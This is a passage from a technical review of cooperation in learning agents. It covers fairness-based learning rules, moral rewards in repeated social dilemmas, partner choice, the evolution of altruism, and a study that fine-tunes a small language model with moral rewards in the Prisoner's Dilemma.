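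The disagreement at 0.8 may arise because the selfish learner is not a sure defector while it is still exploring. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating brings the agent 1 − β + β(0.4 + 0.6p) on average, and defecting brings β(1 − 0.6p). Defecting is better only if

β > 1/(1.6 − 1.2p).

This threshold is 0.625 at p = 0, 0.77 at p = 1/4 and 1 at p = 1/2. A selfish learner that defects whenever it is not exploring cooperates half the time at the start of a run and never at the end. So every mixture with β below 1 initially favours cooperation, and any reason for the agent to defect arises only later.

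| Weight on equality β | Agent cooperates if p is above | Rounds (of 10,000) before defecting pays | Largest shortfall the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 7,100 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | 4,200 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 1,900 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

At β = 0.8, the agent spends about the first 4,200 rounds learning that cooperation is rewarding. By then its exploration rate is already falling, so it may keep cooperating until the end of the run, just as the selfish learner seems to keep defecting in the Stag Hunt. Tennant and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the same agent should learn to defend itself against Always Defect, which never cooperates, even in the early rounds.

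The last column, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, shows a loss that better training would not remove. Even an agent with β = 0.8 and accurate expectations keeps cooperating with an opponent that cooperates 30% of the time, and earns 1.6 points per round instead of the 2 it could guarantee.

### Why fixed weights are a problem

Replacing kindness with the total payoff does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent values the total payoff minus k times the gap between the players' payoffs. Against a defector in the main Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating adds 1 point to the total but opens a gap of 3, so the agent defects if k is above 1/3 and cooperates if it is below.

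With k above 1/3, the agent is safe from exploitation, but if it judges each round separately, it will never be the first to cooperate after mutual defection. With k below 1/3, it cooperates first but then keeps cooperating with a defector forever. The agent needs to be willing to make a small concession, but to stop making it if the other player doesn't reciprocate.

### Weights that depend on the gap

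McAvoy and colleagues (2022) get this behaviour by letting the weights change. Under their rule, called "fairness-mediated team learning", the agent tries to raise the total payoff when the two players' scores are close and to reduce the gap when they are not.

Their agents do not keep a table of Q-values. Each has a memory-one strategy and revises it between long repeated games. A learning step for the agent goes like this:

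1. It compares the average payoffs of the two players under their current strategies and finds the gap d.
2. It picks a goal for this step. With probability exp(−d²/2σ²) the goal is to raise the total payoff, and otherwise it is to reduce the gap.
3. It considers a nearby strategy, made by randomly shifting its probabilities by up to 0.1.
4. It adopts the new strategy if this would serve the chosen goal better, and otherwise keeps the old one.

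A selfish learner considers new strategies in the same way but adopts one only if it raises its own payoff.

The number σ is the agent's tolerance for inequality. McAvoy and colleagues set it to 0.1 for the main Prisoner's Dilemma with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The subtraction changes neither the gaps between scores nor the incentives. At this tolerance, the agent pursues the total payoff 100% of the time when the scores are equal, 61% when they differ by 0.1, 14% when they differ by 0.2, and 1% when they differ by 0.3.

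### From mutual defection to mutual cooperation

The next table shows a simplified path that starts with both players always defecting. It uses the payoffs of the main Prisoner's Dilemma and an agent that responds only to the opponent's last move.

| Agent cooperates after cooperation, after defection | Opponent | Agent earns | Opponent earns | Agent's likely goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Always defects | 2 | 2 | Raise the total |
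| 0, 0.1 | Always defects | 1.9 | 2.2 | Reduce the gap |
| 0.7, 0.1 | Always defects | 1.9 | 2.2 | Reduce the gap |
| 0.7, 0.1 | Always cooperates | 3.3 | 2.4 | Reduce the gap |
| 1, 0.1 | Always cooperates | 3 | 3 | Raise the total |

At first the scores are equal, so the agent tries to raise the total, which it can do by cooperating occasionally. A selfish learner would reject that change because it lowers its own payoff from 2 to 1.9. This occasional cooperation opens a gap of 0.3 between the scores, so the agent now almost always tries to reduce it and will usually take back some of what it gave.

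While the agent moves back and forth like this, its response to cooperation changes at random whenever it adopts a new strategy for some other reason. The opponent never cooperates, so this response doesn't affect either player's payoff. Eventually the agent becomes much more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. The opponent loses 1 point by cooperating and gains 2 when the agent cooperates, so once the difference between the two probabilities exceeds 1/2, a selfish opponent does better by cooperating. In the table, its payoff rises from 2.2 to 2.4.

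The agent is then ahead, with 3.3 points to the opponent's 2.4. The incentive to reduce the gap earlier made the agent less generous, but now it makes the agent return cooperation more reliably, until both players earn 3.

McAvoy and colleagues prove that an agent trying to reduce the payoff gap cannot get stuck at unequal payoffs as long as none of its probabilities is exactly 0 or 1. Some small change in its strategy will always bring the payoffs closer, whatever strategy the opponent uses.

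### How often it works

McAvoy and colleagues started 100,000 pairs of learners from random strategies and let each pair continue until neither player had adopted a new strategy for 10,000 steps. Only about 6% of the selfish pairs reached mutual cooperation, and nearly all the others ended up defecting. When one player in each pair used the fairness rule, over 99% of pairs cooperated. Pairs of selfish learners that started by always defecting never escaped mutual defection, but pairs with one user of the rule reliably did.

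The rule needs both goals. McAvoy and colleagues tried each alone against a selfish learner in the same game. An agent that pursued only the total payoff was exploited in most runs, and one that pursued only fairness got equal payoffs but often with a lot of defection. The total-payoff and equality agents in the 2023 study had the same problems, despite a quite different learning method.

McAvoy and colleagues also tried an agent that combined fairness with its own payoff instead of the total, which is close to inequality aversion. It did about as badly as a second selfish learner. When both players defect, there is no payoff gap to reduce, so this agent pursues its own payoff, and cooperating first would lower that payoff. Researchers have also tried combining an agent's own payoff with a duty penalty in language models. McAvoy and colleagues did not report a comparison with fixed weights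 on fairness and the total payoff, so it isn't clear how much of that combination's success comes from changing the weights.

The next table gives the share of runs that ended close to the highest possible total payoff in several games.

| Game | T, R, P, S | Two selfish learners | One uses the fairness rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, cost 1 and benefit 2 | 2, 1, 0, −1 | 6% | Over 99% |
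| Prisoner's Dilemma that rewards taking turns | 9, 3, 0, −1 | 5% | Over 99% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a large loss for a lone cooperator | 5, 4, 3, 0 | 3% | 20% |
| Main Stag Hunt | 4, 5, 2, 1 | 63% | 90% |
| Stag Hunt with a lower S | 3, 4, 2, 0 | 38% | 60% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (different payoffs) | 4, 3, −1, 0 | 25% | 98% |

In the second game, players who take turns exploiting each other average (9 − 1)/2 = 4 points, more than the 3 from mutual cooperation. A kindness reward would not encourage this pattern, since it rewards only cooperation. With the fairness rule, agents learned to take turns without any information about which pattern of play was best. The rule also worked well in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the equality agent had lowered its own payoff. In that game, two selfish learners often settled into a pattern where one cooperated in every round and the other defected.

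### Getting stuck in the Stag Hunt

The rule did worst in the games with payoffs 5, 4, 3, 0 and 3, 4, 2, 0. In the second game, a Stag Hunt, the two payoffs add up to 4 when both agents defect but only 3 when one cooperates and the other defects. An agent in mutual defection with a constant defector therefore cannot raise the total by cooperating. Both agents already get the same payoff, so there is no gap to reduce, and the agent keeps defecting. Two agents that both use the rule can also get stuck in mutual defection, because each changes its strategy alone and the total rises only if both change.

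McAvoy and colleagues prove that if T + S is greater than 2P, a player starting from mutual defection can raise the total payoff against any opponent. They also prove that otherwise some opponents, such as Always Defect, make this impossible. The rule still helps in games that fail this condition, because many runs start from random strategies that lead to cooperation before both players settle on defecting.

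The trap in the Stag Hunt would also catch an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 2, 0, where T + S equals 2P. This is one of the games in which a moderate kindness weight works well.

The main Stag Hunt passes the test because a lone cooperator raises the total from 4 to 5, but a tenth of runs still fell short, and the proof does not explain why. One possibility is that learners who only make small changes can get stuck at strategies where every small change makes things worse, even though a large one would help. McAvoy and colleagues note that this can happen when some of the probabilities are exactly 0 or 1.

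### What the agent has to observe

The kindness agent needs to know only its own move, and the duty agent needs to know only its own move and the opponent's last one. An agent using the fairness rule needs to know both players' average payoffs and whether a slightly different strategy would raise their total or reduce the gap between them, but it doesn't need to know by how much.

In the simulations, learners got this information without having to play. The computer calculated exactly what each pair of strategies would earn on average, in games with a mean length of 1,000 rounds, and learners could respond to differences as small as a trillionth of a point. An agent that had to learn this by playing would learn much more slowly. If payoffs vary by about 1 point from round to round, and rounds are roughly independent, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 800 rounds with each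 strategy. A run in Tennant and colleagues' study lasted 10,000 rounds, which would be enough for about six such comparisons, and the opponent would also be changing during that time.

To set the tolerance σ, McAvoy and colleagues tried 100 values for each game against a selfish learner and generally kept the one that earned the agent the most. This gave 0.01 for the main Stag Hunt, 0.1 for the standard Prisoner's Dilemma and 1 for the version that rewards taking turns. A designer who doesn't know the game or the opponent in advance could not tune the agent this way, but McAvoy and colleagues report broadly similar results with σ = 0.25 throughout.

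Comparing payoffs is also a problem when players start from unequal positions. McAvoy and colleagues tested a game in which a player loses 1 point by cooperating, but the first player's cooperation gives the second 2 points, while the second's gives the first 5. Mutual cooperation then leaves the first player with 4 points and the second with 1. The original rule treats this outcome as unfair. It did better than selfish learning but often missed the best outcome.

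Their solution is to ask how much each player's payoff would change if the two swapped strategies. If both always cooperate, swapping changes nothing, so the outcome counts as fair even though one player earns more. With this version, over 99% of runs against a selfish learner ended in the best outcome. The same test would also stop the 2-point bonus from making the equality agent exploitable. However, the agent then needs to know both players' current payoffs and what each would earn in the other's place.

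### Can an opponent game the rule?

An opponent could simply try to exploit the agent by defecting forever and collecting its concessions. McAvoy and colleagues did not report this test, but the path traced above suggests the opponent would gain little. Once the agent has given up about 0.1 points per round, it has only a 1% chance at each step of trying to raise the total further. The opponent earns around 2.2, well below the 3 it would get by cooperating.

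Extortion earns little for the same reason. Against an extortioner with χ = 3, the gap is always twice the agent's gain over mutual defection. When the agent earns 2.1 and the extortioner 2.3, the agent already spends most of its steps trying to reduce the gap of 0.2. An opponent can probably still exploit the agent slightly by keeping the gap within the agent's tolerance. For example, defecting in one round out of 30 against a constant cooperator opens a gap of 0.1, which the agent ignores more than half the time at σ = 0.1.

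Lying about payoffs is a more serious threat. Suppose the agent knows the opponent's payoff only from what the opponent reports, and the opponent understates it by half a point. If the agent always cooperates and the opponent defects in one round out of six, the agent earns 2.67 and the opponent 3.17. The agent has no reason to change, because the reported payoffs are equal and it cannot raise the total. An agent that can see the moves and knows the payoff table, as in the games here, does not face this danger, but outside such games people and programs often have private information about how much they gain.

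A designer can also use the method for extortion. McAvoy and colleagues describe a learner that aims for twice its opponent's gain instead of an equal one and, once it is that far ahead, tries to raise the total payoff. Against a selfish learner, it averaged the equivalent of 3.18 points in the main Prisoner's Dilemma, while its opponent averaged 2.59. McAvoy and colleagues do not report how it performs against the fairness rule.

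Newer work removes the tolerance that an opponent might exploit. *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games* (McAvoy, Madhushani Sehwag and colleagues, 2025) describes an "enforcer" that learns from experience to force both players' long-run payoffs to be equal, or nearly so, whatever the opponent does. The opponent can raise its own score only by raising the enforcer's too. Tit for Tat already does this in the ordinary repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but the new method also covers games whose payoffs change over time. One example is a game in which a red and a blue player can pick up coins of either colour, and taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player. Under this method, equal payoffs count as fair only if the players are interchangeable, which rules out games with a built-in advantage.

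The strategies that enforce such relationships can be quite simple. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, prove that if any strategy can enforce a given relationship between expected payoffs in a game with discounting, a player can also enforce it by remembering only the opponent's last move and its own last probability of cooperating.

Forcing payoffs to be equal makes cooperation attractive, but the opponent still has to learn this. The selfish learners in the 2022 simulations compare how whole strategies would perform over a long game, so they respond to a partner that rewards cooperation. Tennant and colleagues' selfish learner updates its estimates after each round, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma it never learned that Tit for Tat rewards cooperation, so the fairness rule might have just as little effect on it.

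## Partner choice and evolution in mixed populations

So far, each agent has faced a single opponent that it could neither choose nor leave. In a population, it meets many kinds of opponents, and a design that does reasonably well against one kind may do badly overall. Agents that can choose their partners might avoid selfish opponents or seek them out. If people copy the agents that score best, a design that earns few points will disappear even if it cooperates well.

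### Sixteen agents of nine types

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put the agents from their 2023 study into populations of 16 and let them choose partners. They kept the selfish learner and the total-payoff, duty, equality and kindness agents, and added an opposite for each moral type. One opposite gets a reward for a low total payoff, another for unequal payoffs, another for every defection, and the last for defecting against an opponent that has just cooperated. In each population, one type held eight places and each of the other eight types held one.

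The payoffs were T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1, as in the main Prisoner's Dilemma, but raised the other player's by 3 instead of 2. The security payoff was 1. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent looked at the last move of each of the other 15 and picked a partner. Each pair then played one round, with each player knowing only the other's last move. Each agent trained one neural network to pick partners and another to choose moves. Throughout training, 10% of its partner choices and 5% of its moves were random. Tennant and colleagues ran each population 20 times.

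By the end, about 70% of agents cooperated in the populations with a total-payoff or kindness majority, compared with about 60% with a duty majority and fewer with an equality majority. The makeup of the population accounts for most of the 70%. Ten of the 16 agents (the eight majority agents, the duty agent and the remaining kind agent) had rewards that favour cooperating with cooperators, and if those ten always cooperated, the rate would be 62.5%. The selfish agent contributed little, since in most populations it cooperated only slightly more often than its random moves would produce, and with a total-payoff majority its cooperation fell to 10% in the second half of training.

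The population of kindness agents cooperated early, dropped to about 60% cooperation around episode 9,000, and recovered to settle at 70% from about episode 13,000. Tennant and colleagues suggest that defecting made an agent more likely to be picked during this unstable period. But a kindness agent gets a reward of 5 each time it cooperates, whoever picks it. The learning method may be the cause instead. With their discount factor of 0.99, always cooperating is worth 500, while defecting once and then always cooperating is worth 495, so the network has to learn a difference of 1%.

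In game payoffs, the moral agents generally did worse than the selfish agents and the opposites. The duty agents did worst of all.

### Why duty agents chose defectors

The duty agents learned very early to cooperate almost all the time. Their population still cooperated less than the kind populations because the duty agents mostly picked partners rewarded for defecting or for a low total payoff, and these partners repeatedly defected on them.

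The duty reward explains this choice, because an agent that always picks a defector can never break its rule against betraying cooperators. With other partners it could break the rule by accident, because it never stops exploring. If 5% of moves are random and half of those are defections, a duty agent defects by accident in 2.5% of rounds. Each accident brings a penalty of 5 if the partner has just cooperated, for an average loss of 0.125 per round with such partners, but no penalty if the partner has just defected. A fully trained duty agent that no longer explored would have no reason to prefer either partner.

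To avoid this small loss in intrinsic reward, the agent gives up 3 points per round. It would earn 3 from a cooperator but earns 0 from a partner that always defects, which is 1 below its security payoff. Its intrinsic reward stayed high, especially when its own kind were in the majority, while the aggressive agents in that population earned unusually high game payoffs. Duty agents made up half of that population but were chosen less than half the time, since even other duty agents avoided them.

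A designer could probably fix this by also giving the agent a reward of 5 for cooperating with a partner that has just cooperated. Cooperators would then be the most rewarding partners. Tennant and colleagues did not test this version. They had no sign that it was needed in the two-player study, because agents there could not choose their opponents.

### Why a selfish agent cooperated among equality agents

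The selfish agent cooperated longest and most in the population with eight equality agents, where it settled at cooperating nearly 40% of the time. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to the equality agents, which also cooperated about 40% of the time.

That can't be the whole explanation, because if partners cooperate 40% of the time whatever the selfish agent does, the selfish agent still earns one point more per round by defecting. It has a reason to cooperate only if its partners respond to its last move, and equality agents plausibly do. With these payoffs, an equality agent gets a reward of 1 when both players make the same move and 0 otherwise. It sees only its partner's last move, so if partners tend to repeat themselves, its best policy is to copy that move.

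A selfish agent that cooperates now would then be more likely to meet cooperation next time, which is worth 3 points to it. Giving up 1 point is worthwhile if that likelihood rises by more than about a third. Kindness and total-payoff agents cannot provide this incentive, because they cooperate with everyone. (In the main Prisoner's Dilemma, where a partner's cooperation is worth only 2, the likelihood would have to rise by more than half.)

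The population was neither very cooperative nor very equal. Its average equality score never rose above 0.7. Unequal rounds score 0 here, so at least 30% of rounds ended with one player exploiting the other. The equal rounds were split about evenly between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

### Partner choice among selfish learners

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2020) found that partner choice can produce cooperation even if every agent is selfish. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (Son, Hailes and Musolesi, 2026) extended their experiment with 32 selfish learners, in a game where cooperation gives the other player five times what the cooperator gives up. With randomly assigned opponents, most runs on densely connected networks ended in complete mutual defection, but mutual cooperation became common when the learners picked their own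 partners.

A defector looks for cooperators to exploit. But if it can see only each agent's last move, it cannot tell agents that always cooperate from those that retaliate. It keeps facing retaliation and eventually learns to cooperate.

More information about partners can help exploiters. When Son and colleagues showed the learners each partner's last five or ten moves, defectors could pick out the constant cooperators, whose records contained almost no defections, and avoid the retaliators. Cooperation still spread, but it peaked at around 100,000 rounds, whereas it had spread within 50,000 when only one move was visible. When the learners saw each partner's identity along with its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30%, because a defector only has to learn to exploit one victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against each of its exploiters separately. When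 they saw longer records as well as identities, cooperation recovered to above 50%.

A kindness agent never learns to retaliate, so a long public record simply makes it easier for exploiters to find.

Partner choice also needs a population in which agents differ. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) proves this for learners that each cooperate with some probability, whatever their partner does. A pair stays together if both cooperate, and otherwise the learner draws a new partner at random.

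Suppose that half of the population always cooperates and half always defects. A learner that defects gets a random new partner, who cooperates with probability 1/2. A learner that cooperates keeps its partner if the partner cooperated and otherwise gets a random new one, so its next partner cooperates with probability 3/4. The difference of 1/4 is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. If everyone behaved alike, the variance would be zero, and keeping a partner would be no better than drawing a new one. Russell and colleagues prove that these learners end up defecting when pairs always stay together or always split up, regardless of how they play.

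In two-round games, cooperation spreads if b × variance is greater than 2c, where c is what a cooperator gives up and b is what its partner gains. The variance cannot exceed 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c. (Russell and colleagues say four times, but their formula gives eight.) In the game with 16 agents, b was only three times c. In longer games, b can be smaller relative to c because a good partnership brings benefits for more rounds. A few kind agents could thus help selfish learners discover cooperation simply by being different from them, although the kind agents might lose points in the meantime.

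### When learning rules compete

The agents in these experiments kept the same reward throughout. McAvoy and colleagues instead had selfish learning compete with their fairness learning rule, which raises the total payoff when the players' payoffs are close and narrows the gap when they are far apart.

The model has two timescales. In the short run, learners are paired at random and keep the same partner for a certain number of learning steps, while each revises its strategy by its own rule. In the long run, rules that earn more than the population average become more common, and the others decline. This could happen because people imitate successful learners or because successful learners have more offspring.

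The result depends on how many steps the learners get before the comparison. In a game equivalent to the main Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish learning wins with fewer than about 20 steps. With somewhat more, either rule can win, depending on which is more common at the start. With about 60 or more, the fairness rule takes over even if only one learner in a thousand uses it at first.

The fairness rule scores poorly in short trials because it makes concessions before its partner has learned to return them. After enough steps, it does better than selfishness even against selfish learners, because a fairness learner and a selfish learner almost always end up cooperating, whereas two selfish learners rarely do. While fairness learners are rare, selfish learners mostly meet each other, so fairness learners earn nearly a point more per round. A selfish learner earns just as much when it meets a fairness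 learner, but that seldom happens until the fairness rule has spread.

Each of the sixty steps comes after a repeated game with an average length of 1,000 rounds, so learners that actually played these games would need about 60,000 rounds. Anyone who compared agents after short trials and copied the winners would tend to select selfish ones.

The fairness rule also displaces selfish learning in the Stag Hunt if the learners have enough steps. It can fail to do so in games where two selfish learners already earn the highest possible average, even if one of them gets much more than the other. Evolution in this model depends only on average payoffs, so equality helps a rule spread only when it helps the players earn more.

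McAvoy and colleagues also argue that people do not learn selfishly, based on their reanalysis of the 2014 experiment. Students initially cooperated about 31% of the time with both a generous program and an extortionate one, but ended up cooperating far more with the generous one. The difference was smaller for milder versions of the two programs, where cooperating leads to less unequal scores. These results are evidence that fairness affects how people learn, but they cannot show that people came to care about fairness through the kind of competition in the model.

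### Altruism that others can see

Preferences can evolve in the same way as learning rules. In Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, each player has an inherited degree of altruism δ between 0 and 1 and values an outcome at

(1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × the other player's payoff.

The parameter δ is the kindness weight w on a different scale, with w = δ/(1 − δ). Players meet once, know each other's δ, and play an equilibrium of the game with payoffs adjusted for each player's δ. Their number of offspring depends only on their unadjusted game payoffs.

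Because δ is visible, a player can change how others treat it by caring about them. A player who will return cooperation but not tolerate defection cooperates with a known altruist and defects against a known egoist. This reciprocity follows from the players' values and what they know about each other, rather than from a programmed rule.

As with a fixed kindness weight, conditional cooperators can exist in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if fear exceeds greed (R + P > T + S). With T = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, R must be above 4. Salahshour and Couzin simulated 10,000 players who all started out selfish. Defectors dominated when R was below 4, while cooperation evolved at higher values, though the population went through cycles.

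The cycles arise because conditional cooperators often fail to cooperate with each other. Take R = 4.5 and two players with δ = 0.15. Each would cooperate if sure the other would, but neither is sure, and in the model they settle on cooperating with probability 1/2. They average 2.63 points. An unconditional cooperator gets 4.5 from the same partners because they know it will cooperate. Unconditional cooperators therefore multiply, which gives defectors more players to exploit. Once defectors are common, conditional cooperators do better again because they refuse to cooperate with defectors.

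Greed equals fear in the main Prisoner's Dilemma and in the game with 16 agents, so under this model visible altruism would not restore cooperation in either. It could if the payoffs were 4, 3, 2 and 0.

The outcome is much better in the Stag Hunt, where the whole population becomes unconditionally cooperative. With the payoffs of the main Stag Hunt, two selfish players in this model each hunt the stag with probability 1/2 and average 3 points. A player with δ above 1/3 always hunts the stag. Its partner knows this and joins in, so both earn 5 points, and altruists spread and replace the selfish players.

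### Altruism that others cannot see

Salahshour and Couzin call the visibility of altruism crucial and leave hidden altruism to future work. In the Stag Hunt, if partners cannot see that a player is an altruist, they still hunt the stag half the time. The altruist then averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3, the same as everyone else, and loses its 2-point advantage. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a hidden altruist that cooperates loses a point and gets nothing in return.

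Earlier work supports this. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, summarise a 2007 model by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya in which players meet at random. Only outcomes with the highest joint payoff survive if players can see each other's preferences, while self-interested behaviour survives if they can't. Güth and Kliemt showed in 1998 that conditional cooperators die out when preferences are hidden, because they cannot adapt to the person they are facing. The known exception, which Alger and Weibull proved for *Homo moralis*, is a population in which similar players tend to meet.

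When agents benefit from being known as kind, unkind agents can gain by pretending to be kind, so *Homo moralis* and altruists would face impostors. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models this by letting preferences evolve together with the abilities to detect others' preferences and to deceive others about one's own.

Wang and Wu let agents choose their partners. In their model, a match is stable only if no two agents would both prefer each other to their current partners, and types that earn more points become more common. When agents can see each other's preferences, the total-payoff agent does at least as well as any rival in the main Prisoner's Dilemma, although selfish opponents exploited it heavily in the 2023 study. A total-payoff agent and a selfish partner earn a combined 5 points, but two total-payoff agents can leave such partners for each other and earn a combined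 6. Selfish agents paired with each other can only defect and may earn less. In the Stag Hunt, both total-payoff and selfish agents do at least as well as any rival, since even selfish agents can agree to hunt the stag.

A kindness agent would have no motive to leave an exploiter, because its reward is the same with any partner. The total-payoff agent is protected because its reward depends on results, which are worse with a selfish partner.

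This protection fails in games where the best total requires unequal payoffs. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, the highest total is 10, with 8 for one player and 2 for the other. A total-payoff agent accepts the 2 in every match, whereas other agents would insist on taking turns. No fixed kindness weight between 0 and 1 works in every game.

Wang and Wu find two preferences that work in every game when types are visible. Agents with the first value their own payoff, but only when the pair achieves the highest possible total. Agents with the second value the total payoff, but only when their partner is of their own type. If types are hidden, the first preference can lose out in many games, because an agent that leaves a bad match may end up with an impostor who ruins the new one. The second still does at least as well as any rival, because its agents place no value on matches with outsiders,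 so the risk of meeting one doesn't deter them from looking for their own type. Its success depends on a narrow loyalty that many people would hesitate to call kindness, and on agents being able to change partners without penalty or delay.

### Refusing to help and paying to punish

In these models, agents survive mostly by withholding cooperation from defectors. This can protect the agent, punish the opponent, or both. In the main Prisoner's Dilemma, answering defection with defection does both.

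*Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (Sasaki and Uchida, 2025) studies a game that separates refusing to help from punishing. A donor can give up c to provide a recipient with b. Refusing to help someone with a bad reputation doesn't reduce the donor's payoff and protects it from a free rider. The donor can also give up an extra amount to fine that person, but gains nothing from doing so in that encounter. Reciprocators help anyone if they received help in the previous round. Otherwise, they help only people with good reputations and fine the rest.

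Their formulas show how fines change the outcome when help gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper. If reciprocators only refuse help, the population settles at half reciprocators and half defectors, with an average payoff of 0.75. If they also give up 0.5 to impose fines of 1.5, reciprocators make up about 70% of the population and the average payoff rises to 1.13, even after subtracting the fines and what reciprocators give up to impose them. If everyone helped everyone, the average payoff would be 2.

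But fines work only if reciprocators make up at least 18% of the population at the start. Otherwise, defectors take over completely, because a few punishers among many defectors constantly pay to impose fines, while each defector is rarely fined. Refusing help works even when reciprocators start out rare.

The "protective defection" in the paper's title refers to how defectors keep unconditional cooperators from spreading, not to self-protection. While defectors are present, unconditional cooperators help them, get bad reputations for it, and always earn less than the defectors do. If the defectors vanished, unconditional cooperators would earn exactly as much as reciprocators and could replace them by chance. Almost nobody would then refuse to help the next defector to arrive.

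## Language models trained to cooperate

Most of the learners described so far began with random moves and had to discover cooperation by trial and error. A language model starts with tendencies learned from human writing and from its developer's training, some of them cooperative. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether the moral rewards from their earlier studies could change these tendencies. They used Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model that Google released in 2024.

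### Four rewards for one small model

The model played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so its security payoff was 1. Each prompt contained the payoff table, both players' last moves, and a question about which action the model would take to get the highest possible score. The prompt omitted the game's name and used the labels "action1" for cooperate and "action2" for defect.

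Training lasted 1,000 episodes. In each one the model played five rounds against Tit for Tat, or three against another language model that was learning at the same time. A standard reinforcement learning method then made the better-rewarded answers more likely. Tennant and colleagues compared four rewards, with five runs of each:

- the model's own game payoff;
- a duty reward of −3 for defecting after the opponent cooperated, and 0 otherwise;
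- the total payoff of both players;
- "game plus duty", which is the model's own payoff minus 3 whenever it breaks the same duty.

In every case, the prompt contained an instruction to get the highest score, so training with the duty and total-payoff rewards had to make the model depart from that instruction.

Game plus duty is the most promising of the four on paper, as its values show.

| Opponent's last move | Opponent's current move | Reward for cooperating | Reward for defecting |
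|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 3 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 0 | 1 |

When the duty reward is added to the game payoff, cooperating earns 2 points more than defecting after the opponent cooperates, whatever the opponent does next, and 1 point less after the opponent defects. An agent that judges each round separately should therefore copy its opponent's last move, like Tit for Tat. The duty reward alone gives an agent no reason to prefer either move after the opponent defects, but the game payoff favours defecting in return.

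A patient agent would cooperate with Tit for Tat. By cooperating once after mutual defection, it gives up 1 point and can then earn 3 per round instead of 1, which is worthwhile if its discount factor is above 1/3. But training of this kind normally credits each answer only with the reward from its own round. That would explain why the model trained on its own payoff learned to defect against Tit for Tat, although both players could have earned 3 per round. Tennant and colleagues describe this outcome as an equilibrium, which is true only for a player that gives the future little weight.

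### What the models learned

The duty model soon almost completely stopped defecting against cooperators. It also learned to cooperate in general, although its reward did not require this. The total-payoff model settled into mutual cooperation with Tit for Tat.

The game-plus-duty model cooperated and defected about equally often, and learned to avoid defecting against an opponent who had just cooperated. Two players who each copy the other's last move would behave the same way. Each episode started from a random previous round. If both players cooperated in that round, two copiers keep cooperating, and if both defected, they keep defecting. If only one cooperated, they alternate, with one cooperating and the other defecting in each round. Averaged over the four possible starts, copiers cooperate exactly half the time.

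However, a mixture of runs that mostly cooperated and runs that mostly defected could look similar, because Tit for Tat soon stops cooperating with a constant defector, which then has few chances to break its duty. Later tests also suggest that the model had not learned to copy its opponent reliably. It broke the duty more often than the model trained on duty alone. When a prompt mentioned the opponent's last move but gave no payoffs, the model answered defection with defection more often than chance would predict, but only the duty and total-payoff models tended to answer cooperation with cooperation.

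Training two models together gave similar results for the game and duty rewards and slightly more defection for the other two. Tennant and colleagues also tried to undo selfish training. They rewarded a model for its own payoff for 500 episodes, then switched to a moral reward for 500 more. These models cooperated less during training than those given a moral reward throughout, but played much like them in the tests.

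Always Defect is the most relevant opponent for studying exploitation. Tennant and colleagues trained models against it, but their appendix only plots the moves over time, without numbers or discussion. Judging by the rewards, the total-payoff reward should teach a model to keep cooperating with a defector, since it gives 4 points for cooperating and 2 for defecting back. Game plus duty favours defecting by 1 point. The duty reward should teach almost nothing, because a model cannot betray an opponent that never cooperates. Training against a defector also doesn't test whether a defector can exploit a model that learned to cooperate with Tit for Tat.

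### Cooperation carried over to other games

Tennant and colleagues next tested the trained models on the original game and four new ones, including a Stag Hunt. Each model played ten matches of five rounds against a random opponent, with the moves renamed "action3" and "action4".

The total-payoff model almost always cooperated, regardless of the game or its opponent's last move. Measured by total payoff, all the models did best in Chicken and did worse in the three coordination games than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Always cooperating with a random player would be enough to produce this order, as the next table shows.

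| Game | Highest possible total | Average total if the model always cooperates | Share of the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 5 | 4.5 | 90% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 5.5 | 69% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| Defective Coordination | 8 | 1 | 13% |

In the Stag Hunt, always defecting would bring an average total of only 2.5, so the lower score there is due to the random opponent. The model made a mistake only in Defective Coordination, where both players get 4 if they choose the move labelled "defect" and 1 if they choose the move labelled "cooperate". A model that maximized the total would have switched to "defect", but this one had learned to cooperate, probably because cooperating had always raised the total in the game it was trained on.

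The duty model almost never defected on a cooperator in any of the five games, and it mostly defected after a defection. Its reward did not favour this retaliation, because it was the same whether the model cooperated or defected in reply. The model also seldom met a defection during training, since it cooperated with Tit for Tat, which cooperated in return. The retaliation may therefore be left over from the original model, Gemma. In the 2023 study, a duty agent's treatment of defectors depended instead on how the program broke ties.

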